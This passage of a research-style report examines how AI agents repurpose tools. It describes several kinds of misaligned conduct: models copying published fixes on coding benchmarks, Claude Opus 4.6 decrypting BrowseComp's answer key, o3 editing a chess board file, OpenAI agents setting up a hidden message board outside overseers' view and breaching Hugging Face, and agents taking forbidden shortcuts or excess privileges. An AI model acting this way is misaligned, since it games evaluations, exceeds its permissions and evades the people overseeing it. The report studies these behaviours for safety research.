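| Multilingual, Jain | All history, most web access | Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.1 |
| | | Composer 2.5 | 7.5 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Jain | All history, most web access | Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 |
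| | | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 |

The size of the effect depends on the set-up as well as the model. On Multilingual, Jain measured a fall of only 4.3 points for Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting, about half the figure in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, even though Jain closed off more. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) estimate that version history inflated the affected models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9%. They ran 38 models through their own harness and compared the results with the developers' published scores. Five published scores were higher than they could reproduce, four of them on SWE-Bench Pro. The leak may explain some of that gap, but differences between harnesses could too.

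To measure how often agents looked up the fix, Jain had a second AI agent read 731 records of Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. A fall in score can't measure this, because an agent may look up a fix it could have written. In 57% of the records, Opus found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the version history. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

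Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with everything open, and it looked up the published fix in 63% of those successes, which make up about 55 points of the score. Closing the history and most of the web lowered the score by 14.1 points. This suggests that the model could have solved about three-quarters of the problems it looked up without the published fix. The estimate is rough because it compares separate sets of runs, and the restrictions also removed legitimate help such as online documentation.

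One of Jain's examples shows how an agent can come to search for an existing solution to its task. The agent was asked to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. It sensibly began by trying to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq already installed on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. Although the evaluators had left no answer in view at that point, the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and began searching for the fix.

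Newer models did this more than older ones in Jain's comparison, although OpenAI's GPT models showed smaller gaps than the newest Claude models. Cursor sells coding agents, which gives it a commercial interest in how people rank them. But Jain reported that Cursor's own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on SWE-Bench Pro.

Gui tested whether agents would look for an existing fix when none was available, by removing the later commits and blocking the network. Each agent ran three times on each of 20 problems from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Nearly every model still looked for the fix, mostly on the hardest problems and after an honest attempt had stalled. The fix lay outside *R*, so the searches gained the agents nothing, but they are evidence that the agents had the propensity to look for a fix without the capability to obtain it.

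Gui concludes that the searching is a "learned shortcut" rather than a sign of intelligence. In Gui's account, models practised on problems whose environments contained the answer, were rewarded for finding it, and kept the habit. This fits with the similar ways in which different models searched, and with OpenAI's listing of answers in version history among the simple shortcuts that make up most of the reward hacking it sees. But Gui did not have access to the models' training, and a stuck human programmer might also check whether somebody had already fixed the bug. Gui also chose the problems partly because they were hard enough to provoke cheating, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents do this in everyday work.

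If Gui is right, the lookup resembles box surfing, which the seekers also learned in training and could then use immediately. A coding agent that reads the history on its first attempt at a new problem may likewise be using a method it found much earlier.

### A web-search test and its answer key

Habit is a weaker explanation for what Claude Opus 4.6 did in early 2026. Anthropic was testing the model on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are on the web but very hard to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists the tools as web search, page fetching and code execution. Search and fetching were for finding the answers, while code let the model handle large amounts of text and call its other tools from a program.

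Anthropic ran the test in two ways. In one, a single agent did all the work. In the other, a coordinating agent with no tools of its own assigned the searching to other agents. In both, the agents were meant to follow clues from page to page until one answer fitted.

Anthropic had expected some leaks, because papers and websites that discuss a test often reproduce its questions. It therefore blocked the agents from opening a list of pages and checked the records for cheating. Using an improved check, it later found 11 problems in the multi-agent run that the model had answered from material about BrowseComp. The model used leaked material for nine of these without first identifying the test, while for the other two it identified the test and then searched for the answers.

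The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes two cases in detail. The model began with ordinary searches, and in one case it processed about 30 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, in 12 languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it suspected that the question came from a test because the wording was oddly specific. It went through known tests one by one, checked 122 sample questions from one of them before ruling it out, and eventually concluded that the test was BrowseComp.

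BrowseComp's answers are published in encrypted form, so an ordinary search does not reveal them. The means of decrypting them are also public, so that other evaluators can score their own models. Opus used its code tool to decrypt the full set. It then confirmed one of the two answers with a normal web search and submitted the other without checking it.

The model decoded the answer key by searching for a page, downloading a file and running a short program. Each step used a tool in a normal way, although none of the tools was meant for decoding answer keys. According to The Decoder, Anthropic does not class the behaviour as a security problem, because nobody had given the model restrictions on how to search. The company says it had never seen a model do this before. Its list of blocked pages protected against answers that a model might come across, but not against a model that worked out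 which test it was taking.

Opus had the idea in 18 runs, but it worked in only two. The other 16 attempts failed for practical reasons, such as a file in a format its tools could not read or a site that required a login. In terms of the two probabilities that multiply to give the rate of a new use, most of the failures came after the model had thought of the use and decided to try it. A better file reader might have turned several of these failures into successes without making the model any more inventive. In four cases, the model abandoned the problem to look for the test and never gave a usable answer.

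The 11 problems make up 0.87% of the multi-agent run. In the single-agent run, the improved check found three, or 0.24%. These numbers are too small to conclude with confidence that teams of agents find such shortcuts more than three times as often. If the true rates were equal, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The three also exclude any that the original check had caught, so 0.24% may be too low. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic found similar numbers in the two runs, with 11 in the multi-agent run and nine in the single-agent run.

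The published scores fell only slightly. Anthropic marked the three single-agent answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent run, it blocked the leaking pages and reran the model on the 11 problems. The model solved eight of them, so the score fell by three problems, from 86.81% to 86.57%. As with Jain's coding problems, the model could usually reach the answer in the intended way too. Sonnet 4.6 solved only five of its 11 problems on the second attempt.

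The eight correct answers should be read with some care, because Anthropic reran only the flagged problems, and a model that solves a hard question on a second try might have failed it on another. They do show that a model may still be able to answer a question after a long run of failed searches like those that came before the two decoded answers. They don't settle how an evaluator should score the original 11 runs.

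### A package service that became a message board

In the first three cases, each agent gained something for its own task. OpenAI's agents gained a way to reach each other through Artifactory, the internal service that the company had left open to them for installing software. OpenAI meant the agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing. It gave some of them tools for delegating work and communicating, but many of the environments involved here lacked those tools.

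Like the office assistants' shared calendar, the service could also hold text that other agents could read. On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking whether anyone had found a file it was missing. In its recorded reasoning, the agent judged that this would probably not work. By late May an internal team had seen an agent using the service for messages, but the people who later handled the problem did not learn how significant this was.

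On 4 July the volume of activity brought the service down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. By 8 July agents had set up a new board on the rebuilt service. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July. Two days after the alert, it disclosed its part in what had become a wider incident, in which agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August.

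Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the incident with the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly 60 each. The experiments had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Many of those that did had tasks that were impossible to complete because of an oversight.

The messages mattered because the agents were working on separate problems and could now pick up where others had stopped. They asked for help, shared what they had found and divided up the work. Some agents found the board but declined to join in. They could read it too, so they differed from the others in propensity.

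OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from its multi-agent training, in which agents learn to work together through tools provided for that purpose. It also found that such channels often started with a single agent leaving itself a note. Another agent would find the note and realise that it could leave messages in the same place. If that is the usual course, no agent has to invent the message board in one step, because the first only needs somewhere to keep notes and the second only has to notice that it can read them.

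An evaluator who asked whether one agent could leave text that another could read would have found the answer in a description of the service. OpenAI had treated the agents as isolated because they ran in separate sandboxes, but all the sandboxes were connected to the same store. The volume of use would have been much harder to foresee, and OpenAI dealt with it only after the service failed under the load.

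### What the cases have in common

Two more incidents from 2026 are similar. The AI company Prime Intellect expected every model to fail a task after it turned off web access, but one run succeeded because the agent reached the web through the connection it used to call its own model. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a software package had obtained the original source code through a tool it was supposed to use only as a reference for testing.

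The four main cases line up as follows.

| Case | Tool and its intended use | Planned route | Use that nobody had planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Command line, for entering moves | Beat a much stronger player | Change the stored board |
| Coding tests | Version history, for studying past changes | Work out a fix from the old code | Read the fix that came later |
| BrowseComp | Search and code, for research on the web | Follow clues to an obscure fact | Find and decode the test's answers |
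| Package service | Shared store, for installing software | Solve a problem alone | Leave messages for other agents |

All of these tools are general-purpose. A command line can change nearly any file its user can access, and a package store can hold text unrelated to software. Only the evaluator's description made them tools for chess or for installing packages, and that description is a convention in Norman's sense. A program that accepted only legal chess moves would have prevented the agent from editing the board directly.

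Narrower tools can also get in the way of legitimate work. Jain's single-commit history prevents agents from reading the fix, but it also stops them from finding out when a bug appeared, which is a normal part of the job. He points out that some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses a project's history and surroundings. Evaluators running such a test can't close the shortcut by removing the tool, so they have to decide which parts of its contents the agent may see.

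The second common feature is that the agent's planned route was blocked, though this fits some cases better than others. It fits chess almost perfectly, since o3 won no normal games. It also fits many of the agents on OpenAI's message board and the two BrowseComp problems on which Opus had already failed hundreds of times. It fits the coding tests less well. Gui's agents mostly went looking for answers after they had stalled, but Opus 4.8 retrieved answers to many problems that it could apparently have solved. An open route may therefore make repurposing less likely without preventing it. Evaluators also tend to choose difficult tasks, because easy ones no longer distinguish between good models, and this alone would make blocked routes common in these cases.

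Finally, the tools already allowed the decisive step. The chess models could write to the board's file, and Opus 4.6 had no instruction against looking for the test. The OpenAI agents later went well beyond what anybody had allowed them, but to leave their first notes they needed only a shared place to write text. An evaluator who reviewed each permission separately could have approved all of them, because the trouble came from a permission combined with something else in the environment, such as a board stored in an ordinary file or a second agent connected to the same store.

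The evaluators had thought about shortcuts. The SWE-bench team had tried to delete the later commits, Anthropic had blocked pages with leaked answers, and OpenAI had cut off internet access. Each blocked the shortcut it expected but left another available, as the researchers did when they disabled the robot arm's gripper.

The uses were fairly ordinary. System administrators edit files from a command line, programmers check whether a newer version has fixed their bug, and people leave notes for each other in shared folders. Language models are trained on many descriptions of all three. The hide-and-seek seekers, by contrast, rode a box in a way that works only in a simulation with unusual physics. So the four cases are good evidence that agents use familiar functions where evaluators didn't expect them, but much weaker evidence that agents can discover functions nobody has described.

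## How well do language models notice new uses for things?

Language models do poorly on tests of finding new uses for objects. In CreativityBench, a 2026 test, the best model picked the right part of the right household object only about a quarter of the time. This seems to conflict with cases where agents rewrote a chess board's file or turned a package service into a message board. Several explanations could reconcile the test results with these cases, but researchers have tested only parts of them.

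### Functional fixedness

Psychologists have long known that people have the same difficulty. In Karl Duncker's box problem, participants must use boxes, tacks and matches to fix three candles to a wall and light them. The solution is to tack the boxes to the wall and stand the candles in them. Fewer people find this solution when the materials are inside the boxes than when they are beside the boxes. *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* recounts the argument of Duncker, whose book on problem solving appeared in 1935, that people fixate on the usual functions of objects. Psychologists call this functional fixedness.

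*Functional fixedness in chimpanzees* (Ebel, Völter and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect. Eight chimpanzees drank juice through a hose, while another eight only handled it. Each then had to get a food pellet out of a tube with a hose, a stick or a string, and only the hose would work. All eight that had only handled the hose eventually solved the problem, compared with five of the eight that had drunk through it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the chimpanzees that had drunk through the hose were reliably slower, and they were still slower nine months later. They touched the hose as soon as the others did, so they had noticed it but not its new use.

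It isn't obvious whether a language model would have this problem. Most of what it has read about boxes is presumably about storing things in them, but it has also read about far more odd uses of boxes than any one person has seen.

### Two early tests

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander et al., 2023) contains 1,683 problems meant to work against functional fixedness. GPT-4 drafted each problem, then made it harder by adding some objects that would not help and a detail that ruled out an earlier solution. Human checkers judged 1,306 of them solvable, and 82% of those needed an unconventional use, such as rolling something out with a wine bottle. GPT-4 gave an efficient solution to 18.9% of the solvable problems and an infeasible one to 37.5%. Its most common mistake was to use a tool in a way that could not work, such as stapling duct tape onto broken glasses.

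On a sample of 323 problems, a randomly chosen human answer was correct 65.1% of the time, while most of the models were correct between 35% and 42% of the time. Creativity explains only part of this gap. When Tian and colleagues collected several answers to each problem, people were slightly worse than GPT-4 at finding a solution that worked, but they did better overall because GPT-4 seldom recognised that a problem had no solution. GPT-4 also beat people on gardening, farming and fishing problems, where it could draw on specialist knowledge, such as the fact that garlic water repels aphids.

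A year later, *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 36 versions of text-based escape-room games, where a player might have to use soap to free a rusty zip. Players could move around, click on things, type in codes, apply a tool to an object or combine two tools. They got a hint after 50 actions without progress. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed an average of 9.0 hints and 690 actions per game, while people needed 4.3 hints and 258 actions. Larger models often gave up on an idea too early. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro clicked on a safe with a slot and then walked away, although it was carrying the card that fitted.

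The researchers then added two modules to the agent. One prompted it to suggest uses whenever it found a new tool or problem, and the other kept a list of unsolved problems and failed attempts. With both modules, GPT-4o's hints fell from 10.3 to 5.0 per game and its actions from 724 to 453. The model had not changed, so some of its earlier trouble came from how it searched.

### CreativityBench

Both of those tests mix the discovery of a new use with planning and other skills. In CreativityBench, from May 2026, Qian and colleagues tried to isolate the discovery by recording exactly what makes each use possible. They had GPT-5.2 divide 3,816 household objects into 26,238 parts, list the attributes of each part, and derive about 157,000 affordances from those attributes:

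object → parts → attributes → affordances

Some attributes are fixed, such as a part's shape or rigidity, and others depend on its current state. An empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion. Each affordance consists of an action and conditions on the tool, its surroundings and the thing it acts on. A drinking glass can cut only materials softer than glass, and only after someone breaks it.

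The researchers built about 14,000 tasks by first picking an affordance, then generating a situation that called for it and adding other objects that would do the job less well. Ten models received written descriptions of every object and its parts, and had to choose an object and a part and explain how to use them. On average, they chose the right object in 51.5% of tasks, but the right object and part in only 19.1%. Each object has about seven parts on average, so random guessing would find the right object and part about 1% to 4% of the time, depending on the number of objects. The models did much better than that, but they often chose the right object and the wrong part.

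A model that named the right part did not necessarily understand the mechanism. Another model rated the explanations given with correct choices, and they averaged 3.2 out of 5 for understanding of the physical properties involved.

Prompting the models to reason step by step about the task, the attributes and the possible uses made little difference. On a sample of about 1,400 tasks, the scores of eight models changed by an average of less than one percentage point. Ministral-3-14B gained 3.9 points and GPT-5 mini lost 1.2. All the models did worse when they had to ask for the object descriptions one at a time. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3%, and it answered after only 2.6 turns on average.

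People also did badly. Ten people with a background in science or engineering worked on 100 of the tasks and found the right object and part only 14.6% of the time, less often than the best model. Qian and colleagues say this is because people had to keep track of so many written attributes. That is plausible, but the models may have made some of their mistakes for the same reason, in which case the test partly measures the ability to keep track of attributes.

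Each task has only one official answer, which a language model selected and checked. When a model chose a different answer, the judging model nearly always preferred the official one, but it had seen the arguments for that answer. Human reviewers rated the official answers 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness. The scores are therefore stronger evidence that models miss the best use than that they can't find a workable one.

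### Newer models and extra training

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, included newer models and replaced most of the written descriptions with pictures. A model first saw a whole scene and could then ask for close-ups of objects and their parts. GPT-5.4 looked at an average of 1.7 objects per task. When it chose the wrong part, it had looked at the right one 6% of the time.

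| Test | Who took it | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreativityBench, text | Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| | People, on 100 tasks | 45.0% | 14.6% |
| Follow-up, pictures | GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 19.2% |
| | Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| | Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3% | 15.6% |
| | Qwen3-VL-4B after extra training | 58.3% | 41.7% |

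The last two rows are the most informative. The researchers trained a small model on examples of careful inspection, and then on pairs of answers, one based on visible evidence and the other plausible but wrong. Its score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, well above the scores of all the larger models without this training, and it needed a third as many turns. None of the test objects appeared in the training, but both sets of tasks came from the same collection of affordances, so the model may also have learned what counts as a good answer in that collection. Even so, a few hundred training tasks more than doubled the score, so a low score on such a test can't be a fixed limit of language models.

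### Lomekwi's locked doors

All of these tests give the model a problem that calls for a clever use of something. A deployed agent usually gets no such cue, and it may have an ordinary method that works well enough. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, July 2026) uses a game in which discovering a new use is optional.

The player has to open 9, 10 or 11 locked doors within a limited number of actions. Examining a door gives the player a shard and the key to a random door, which may be a key they already have. There are two, three or four types of shard, and combining one particular pair of types builds a machine that produces the key to any door it is used on. The instructions list "combine" as an action but don't mention a machine. The researchers also replaced the names of the doors, keys, shards and machine with random letters in every run, so that a model couldn't rely on knowledge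 from other games.

The player can therefore win by brute force, examining doors until all the keys have turned up, or by building the machine. For *n* doors, the action limit is

*B* = ⌊1.2(*nH*ₙ + *n*)⌋, where *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*

Here *nH*ₙ is the average number of examinations needed to find every key by luck, and the other *n* actions open the doors. With ten doors this gives 47 actions, and brute force succeeds about 81% of the time. Building the machine is safer, because even with four shard types and the worst luck in combining them, the player has at least 21 actions for finding the shards, which is enough 99.1% of the time.

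Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues describe play with five probabilities:

- curiosity, C: the player at some point holds the right shards;
- recognition, R: it builds the machine, given that it holds them;
- efficiency, E: it wins, given that it has built the machine;
- success without the tool, G: it wins and has not built the machine;
- overall success, S: it wins by either method.

(This R is a probability, and has nothing to do with the reachable set *R*.) Every win happens either with the machine or without it, so

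S = P(win and build) + P(win and no build)

The second term is G. For the first, nobody can build the machine without holding the shards, so the probability of building it is P(hold) × P(build | hold), or CR. Multiplying by the probability of winning once it is built gives CRE, and therefore

S = CRE + G

This follows from the definitions alone and holds for any player. Suppose a model has C = 0.9, R = 0.2, E = 0.8 and G = 0.3. It wins with the machine in 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 of its games, and S = 0.444. If R rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, CRE becomes 0.36 and S becomes 0.66.

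Holding G fixed makes recognition look more valuable than it probably is. The model plays 82% of its games without the machine at R = 0.2, but only 55% at R = 0.5. To keep G at 0.3 when R rises to 0.5, it would have to win 55% of the games it plays without the machine, up from 37%. If it still won only 37% of them, G would fall to about 0.20 and S would reach only 0.56.

### Larger models built the machine less often

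The researchers ran three Claude models and seven Qwen models 180 times each. Larger models generally won more games, and curiosity and efficiency mostly rose with size, but recognition fell. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and a version of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) built it less often than one with 4 billion.

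But R combines noticing a possibility with acting on it, as the rate of messages did in the calendar example. A model has a low R if it never thinks of combining the shards, or if it thinks of doing so but decides to keep examining doors.

A second experiment partly separated the two. Qwen models had to do a long division, either by hand or with 4 to 20 tools that had uninformative names. One tool returned the answer and the others returned "no result". The smallest Qwen3.5 model found the working tool in 29% of cases and the largest in 2%. Over the same range, overall success rose from 46% to 88%, because the larger models could do the division themselves. The largest used no tools in 154 of its 180 runs, which was sensible given the strict budget and the uninformative names. The smallest model found the working tool more often because it tried everything, not through insight.

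The researchers then told the models in the prompt that exactly one of the tools could solve the problem, without saying which. The largest Qwen3.5 model found it 60% of the time, up from 2%, and the largest Qwen3 model found it 85% of the time, up from 6%. So these models could often find the tool, but usually didn't look for it until they were told it existed.

The case that larger models notice less is therefore weak, and other limits of the study weaken it further. Only two companies' models played the game, and only one company's did the division. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, so the Claude models can only be ranked from small to large. Brute force also won the door game often enough to be a reasonable choice, which it would not be in a game that needed hundreds of examinations. And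 because "combine" was on the list of actions, building the machine was closer to finding a feature nobody had pointed out than to strict repurposing.

### Why the same weakness may not show in software

Software gives an agent quick feedback. At a command line, an agent can try an idea and see within seconds whether it worked, so it can go through many bad ideas before finding a good one. In CreativityBench, it has to commit to one answer without trying anything. Even in the version where models ask for descriptions, they learn more about the objects but don't see what happens when the objects are used.

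In escape-room games, agents see the results of their actions, and how they handle this feedback clearly matters. Keeping a list of unsolved problems and failed attempts alone cut the number of hints GPT-4o used from 9.8 to 6.8 on EscapeBench games of normal difficulty. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models puzzles built from unfamiliar software tools and told them after each failed attempt which inputs were wrong. On puzzles with 15 linked tools and items, the best model solved 83.3% and people solved 85.0%. However, the models were using the tools as intended, and all of them received feedback. Some versions of the EscapeBench games give no feedback on misdirected actions, but the main scores average over all versions, so they don't show how much feedback helps a model find a new use.

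Knowledge of software is another likely reason, because the uses in the recorded incidents were ordinary. GPT-4's better results on gardening problems in MacGyver fit this explanation, although people may just know less about gardening. Models also did worse on rarer uses in CreativityBench, which fits too, but more common uses were no easier in the follow-up with pictures. Of the experiments here, only that follow-up gave a model more knowledge, through extra training, and measured the result. The training concerned household objects.

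Lomekwi scrambles names to remove the advantage of familiar ones. In a trial of three naming schemes, Claude Opus won 26 of 40 games with single letters, 24 with invented words and none with random strings. With invented words, it sometimes made up rules for a fantasy game. The trial shows that names matter a great deal, but it didn't test meaningful names, so it can't show how much familiar ones would have helped.

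Long runs might also give an agent time to stumble on a new use, as Claude Opus 4.6 did after hundreds of failed web searches. The tests offer little evidence that time alone explains this. In EscapeBench, models that had gone 15 actions without progress rarely made any afterward. In the test with pictures, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took three times as many turns as GPT-5.4 and got the same score. In AgentEscapeBench, longer puzzles were harder for both models and people. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60% of the puzzles with 25 linked tools and items, while people solved 80%.

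The number of runs may matter more than their length. A benchmark counts every failure, whereas an incident becomes known because at least one agent succeeded. Opus rarely went looking for the web-search test's answers, which is consistent with a model that seldom notices such opportunities. Rare successes across many runs can't explain all the incidents, since o3 tampered with the chess game in most of its runs.

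Finally, the software agents often had no easy alternative. The long-division experiment supports this explanation only in part. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the models that could do the division by hand were the ones that ignored the tools, but the models also differed in size and many other ways. The largest Qwen3 model doesn't fit the pattern, because it solved none of its 180 problems by hand and still seldom found the working tool. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains such cases, but they did not test this.

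In the tests, telling a model that a useful tool existed had a large effect. Agents working on software may reach the same belief without being told. For example, the coding agent working on the jq bug inferred that a fix already existed, which gave it a good reason to search, whereas agents are given no comparable reason to inspect the tip of a key.

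## What makes repurposing more likely?

Several conditions might make repurposing more likely. One is failure. The coding agent that went looking for the jq fix had first failed to reproduce the bug. Other conditions are long runs, training, greater capability, and the tools and instructions an agent receives. Researchers have tested some of these in experiments, changing one condition and keeping everything else the same. For others, they have found only a correlation with repurposing, and something else may explain the correlation.

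Any of these conditions could make an agent more likely to think of a new use for a tool, or more likely to act on one it has already thought of. Most of the experiments leave a shortcut where the agent will easily find it, so they mainly measure willingness to use it. Many also concern forbidden or excessive uses of a tool, which are close to repurposing but not quite the same.

### Blocked and impossible tasks

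According to OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The other 700 made up only 7% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

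This is a correlation, and some of it would appear even if failure did not affect an agent's willingness to break rules. An agent that solves its task can stop, while one that fails has more time to find the board and more reason to ask for help. An agent's beliefs about its task may also matter more than whether the task is actually impossible. OpenAI found that most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but thought the grader would reject it because they had not used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method. Some agents continued for days without affecting their scores.

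The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a similar but smaller case in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. A set-up mistake had made a security task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alert. It's unclear from this one case what the model would have done with a working version of the task.

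*Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, tested the effect of a blocked route. It used seven workplace tasks for agents with a command line, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run over budget. The agent may scale the service down or ask for an extension, but company policy forbids taking credits from another team without approval. Each task had eight versions, and ten models ran three times on every version, for 1,680 runs in total and 210 per version across the seven tasks.

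In the baseline version, the official procedure works and the policy forbids the shortcut. Another version changes only the official procedure, so that it cannot succeed. Blocking the official procedure raised the share of runs in which agents took the shortcut by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 runs in 210, the largest effect of any change. The models usually tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut when that stalled. In the budget task, scaling down still left a shortfall of 500 credits. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

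This is the best evidence that a blocked route causes agents to take shortcuts, but the rate varied widely between models. Agents took the shortcut in only 86 of the 1,680 runs (5.1%), and 57 of those runs came from two Gemini models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. However, Opus 4.6 decoded BrowseComp's answers, so good behaviour in one test doesn't rule out repurposing in another.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts had been most common. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report problems, a clearer statement of the rule, and an approved way to record that the task was blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. Groups of 18 are small, but chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The effect of a blocked route therefore seems to depend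 partly on whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop.

A temporary tool failure can have a similar effect. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools. Three tools were narrow, and three carried more authority than the task needed, such as administrator access. Any of the six could do the job, but the narrow ones sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. In more than 30% of tasks, six of the models used a stronger tool before trying all three narrow ones.

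GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool much less often, in 53 tasks. It did so straight away in 5 tasks, after one narrow tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. Fewer runs were left at each stage, so the chance of switching rose even faster than these counts. The researchers caused the failures, which makes this stronger evidence than a plain correlation, but they compared earlier and later choices in the same runs, not runs with and without failures.

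The agents had permission to use all six tools for these tasks, so this was overreach, not repurposing. *FORTIS* (2026), another test of overreach, found that models also choose a more powerful tool over a narrow one because it has an optional feature the narrow one lacks.

### Urgency and high stakes

The effect of pressure is also harder to judge when the permitted tool doesn't work. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gives each agent a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions explain that either would complete the task, but forbid the harmful one and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about finishing the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time. All four models in the main comparison chose it more often under pressure.

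However, an agent reading the last and most urgent message had also spent much longer on a route that could not work than one reading the first. The researchers applied six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, money problems and threats to the agent's own survival, and Gemini's rates under all six were between 73.9% and 81.8%. These rates are close together for such different messages, so the failing tool common to all six may have mattered more than the messages' content.

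The results of *Instrumental Choices* are consistent with this. Telling agents that success was critical did not increase shortcuts nearly as much as blocking the official procedure did. The official procedure still worked in the high-stakes versions, so an experiment that varied urgency and blocking separately could show whether urgency matters mainly when an agent is already stuck.

### Longer runs and more reasoning

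OpenAI gave its ExploitGym agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above those in its public products. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI says agents with very large amounts of reasoning mainly drove the incident. It also found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as their runs went on.

A longer run, like repeated runs, gives an agent more chances to repurpose something, even if its behaviour never changes. The chance per step may also rise during a run. GPT-5.2 provides some evidence for this, since it became more likely to switch after each tool it tried, but those runs lasted at most five turns and the tools were failing.

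Task difficulty could entirely explain a link between long runs and repurposing in the OpenAI figures, because hard tasks take longer and agents are more likely to get stuck on them. It is also possible that unsolved tasks dominate the message board mainly because agents spent so long on them. Running the same tasks with different limits on run length would help to separate these explanations, especially if some tasks were easy and others impossible. OpenAI's analysis looks back at an incident, so it is weaker evidence than such an experiment would be.

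More reasoning could also help an agent notice that an action isn't allowed. Some agents on the board reasoned about whether their actions were allowed and withdrew. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating, and some held back while others went ahead. Extra reasoning may therefore make repurposing more likely in some models and less likely in others.

### Training

OpenAI also searched the records of a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. It found that the model probed its surroundings outside the task's limits more often as training went on, particularly when tools or internet access were missing or faulty. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, rose sharply.

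Rewarding repurposing during training can make it more likely. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a test social-media site and make the post's "updated" time match a given value, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the system, found that its browser had far wider permissions than it needed, and used them to change the time. The scoring rule checked the result and gave the agent a positive reward, which made similar exploration more likely in later attempts.

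A simple model of reinforcement learning shows why broken tasks matter so much here. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut with probability *q* and the planned route otherwise, and their average rewards are *r*ₛ and *r*ₚ. If *q* = σ(θ), where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before and θ is an adjustable number in the model, the average reward is *qr*ₛ + (1 − *q*)*r*ₚ. Training changes θ in proportion to the slope of this reward:

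*q*(1 − *q*)(*r*ₛ − *r*ₚ)

If the shortcut earns 1 and the planned route earns 0.9, the difference in reward is only 0.1. On an impossible task, the planned route earns 0, so the difference is 1 and training reinforces the shortcut ten times as strongly. The other factor is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the fraction of attempts in which the agent takes the shortcut. This factor is about 25 times larger when the agent takes the shortcut half the time than when it does so 1% of the time. A rare shortcut can therefore spread slowly at first and then much faster. If the agent never takes the shortcut, *q* is zero and training can't reinforce it.

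Real training involves far more than two options, but the model suggests how a few broken tasks could have a large influence. A habit learned on impossible tasks might then carry over to solvable ones. That would fit the coding results, in which Opus 4.8 looked up fixes for many bugs it could apparently have fixed itself, but nobody has shown that its habit began this way.

OpenAI's evidence about training is correlational. Models usually become more capable during training, so the trend could instead reflect a growing ability to find new uses for tools. Other AI systems identified the behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, after OpenAI had adjusted them to catch what happened in the incident. Comparing training with and without broken tasks would be more convincing.

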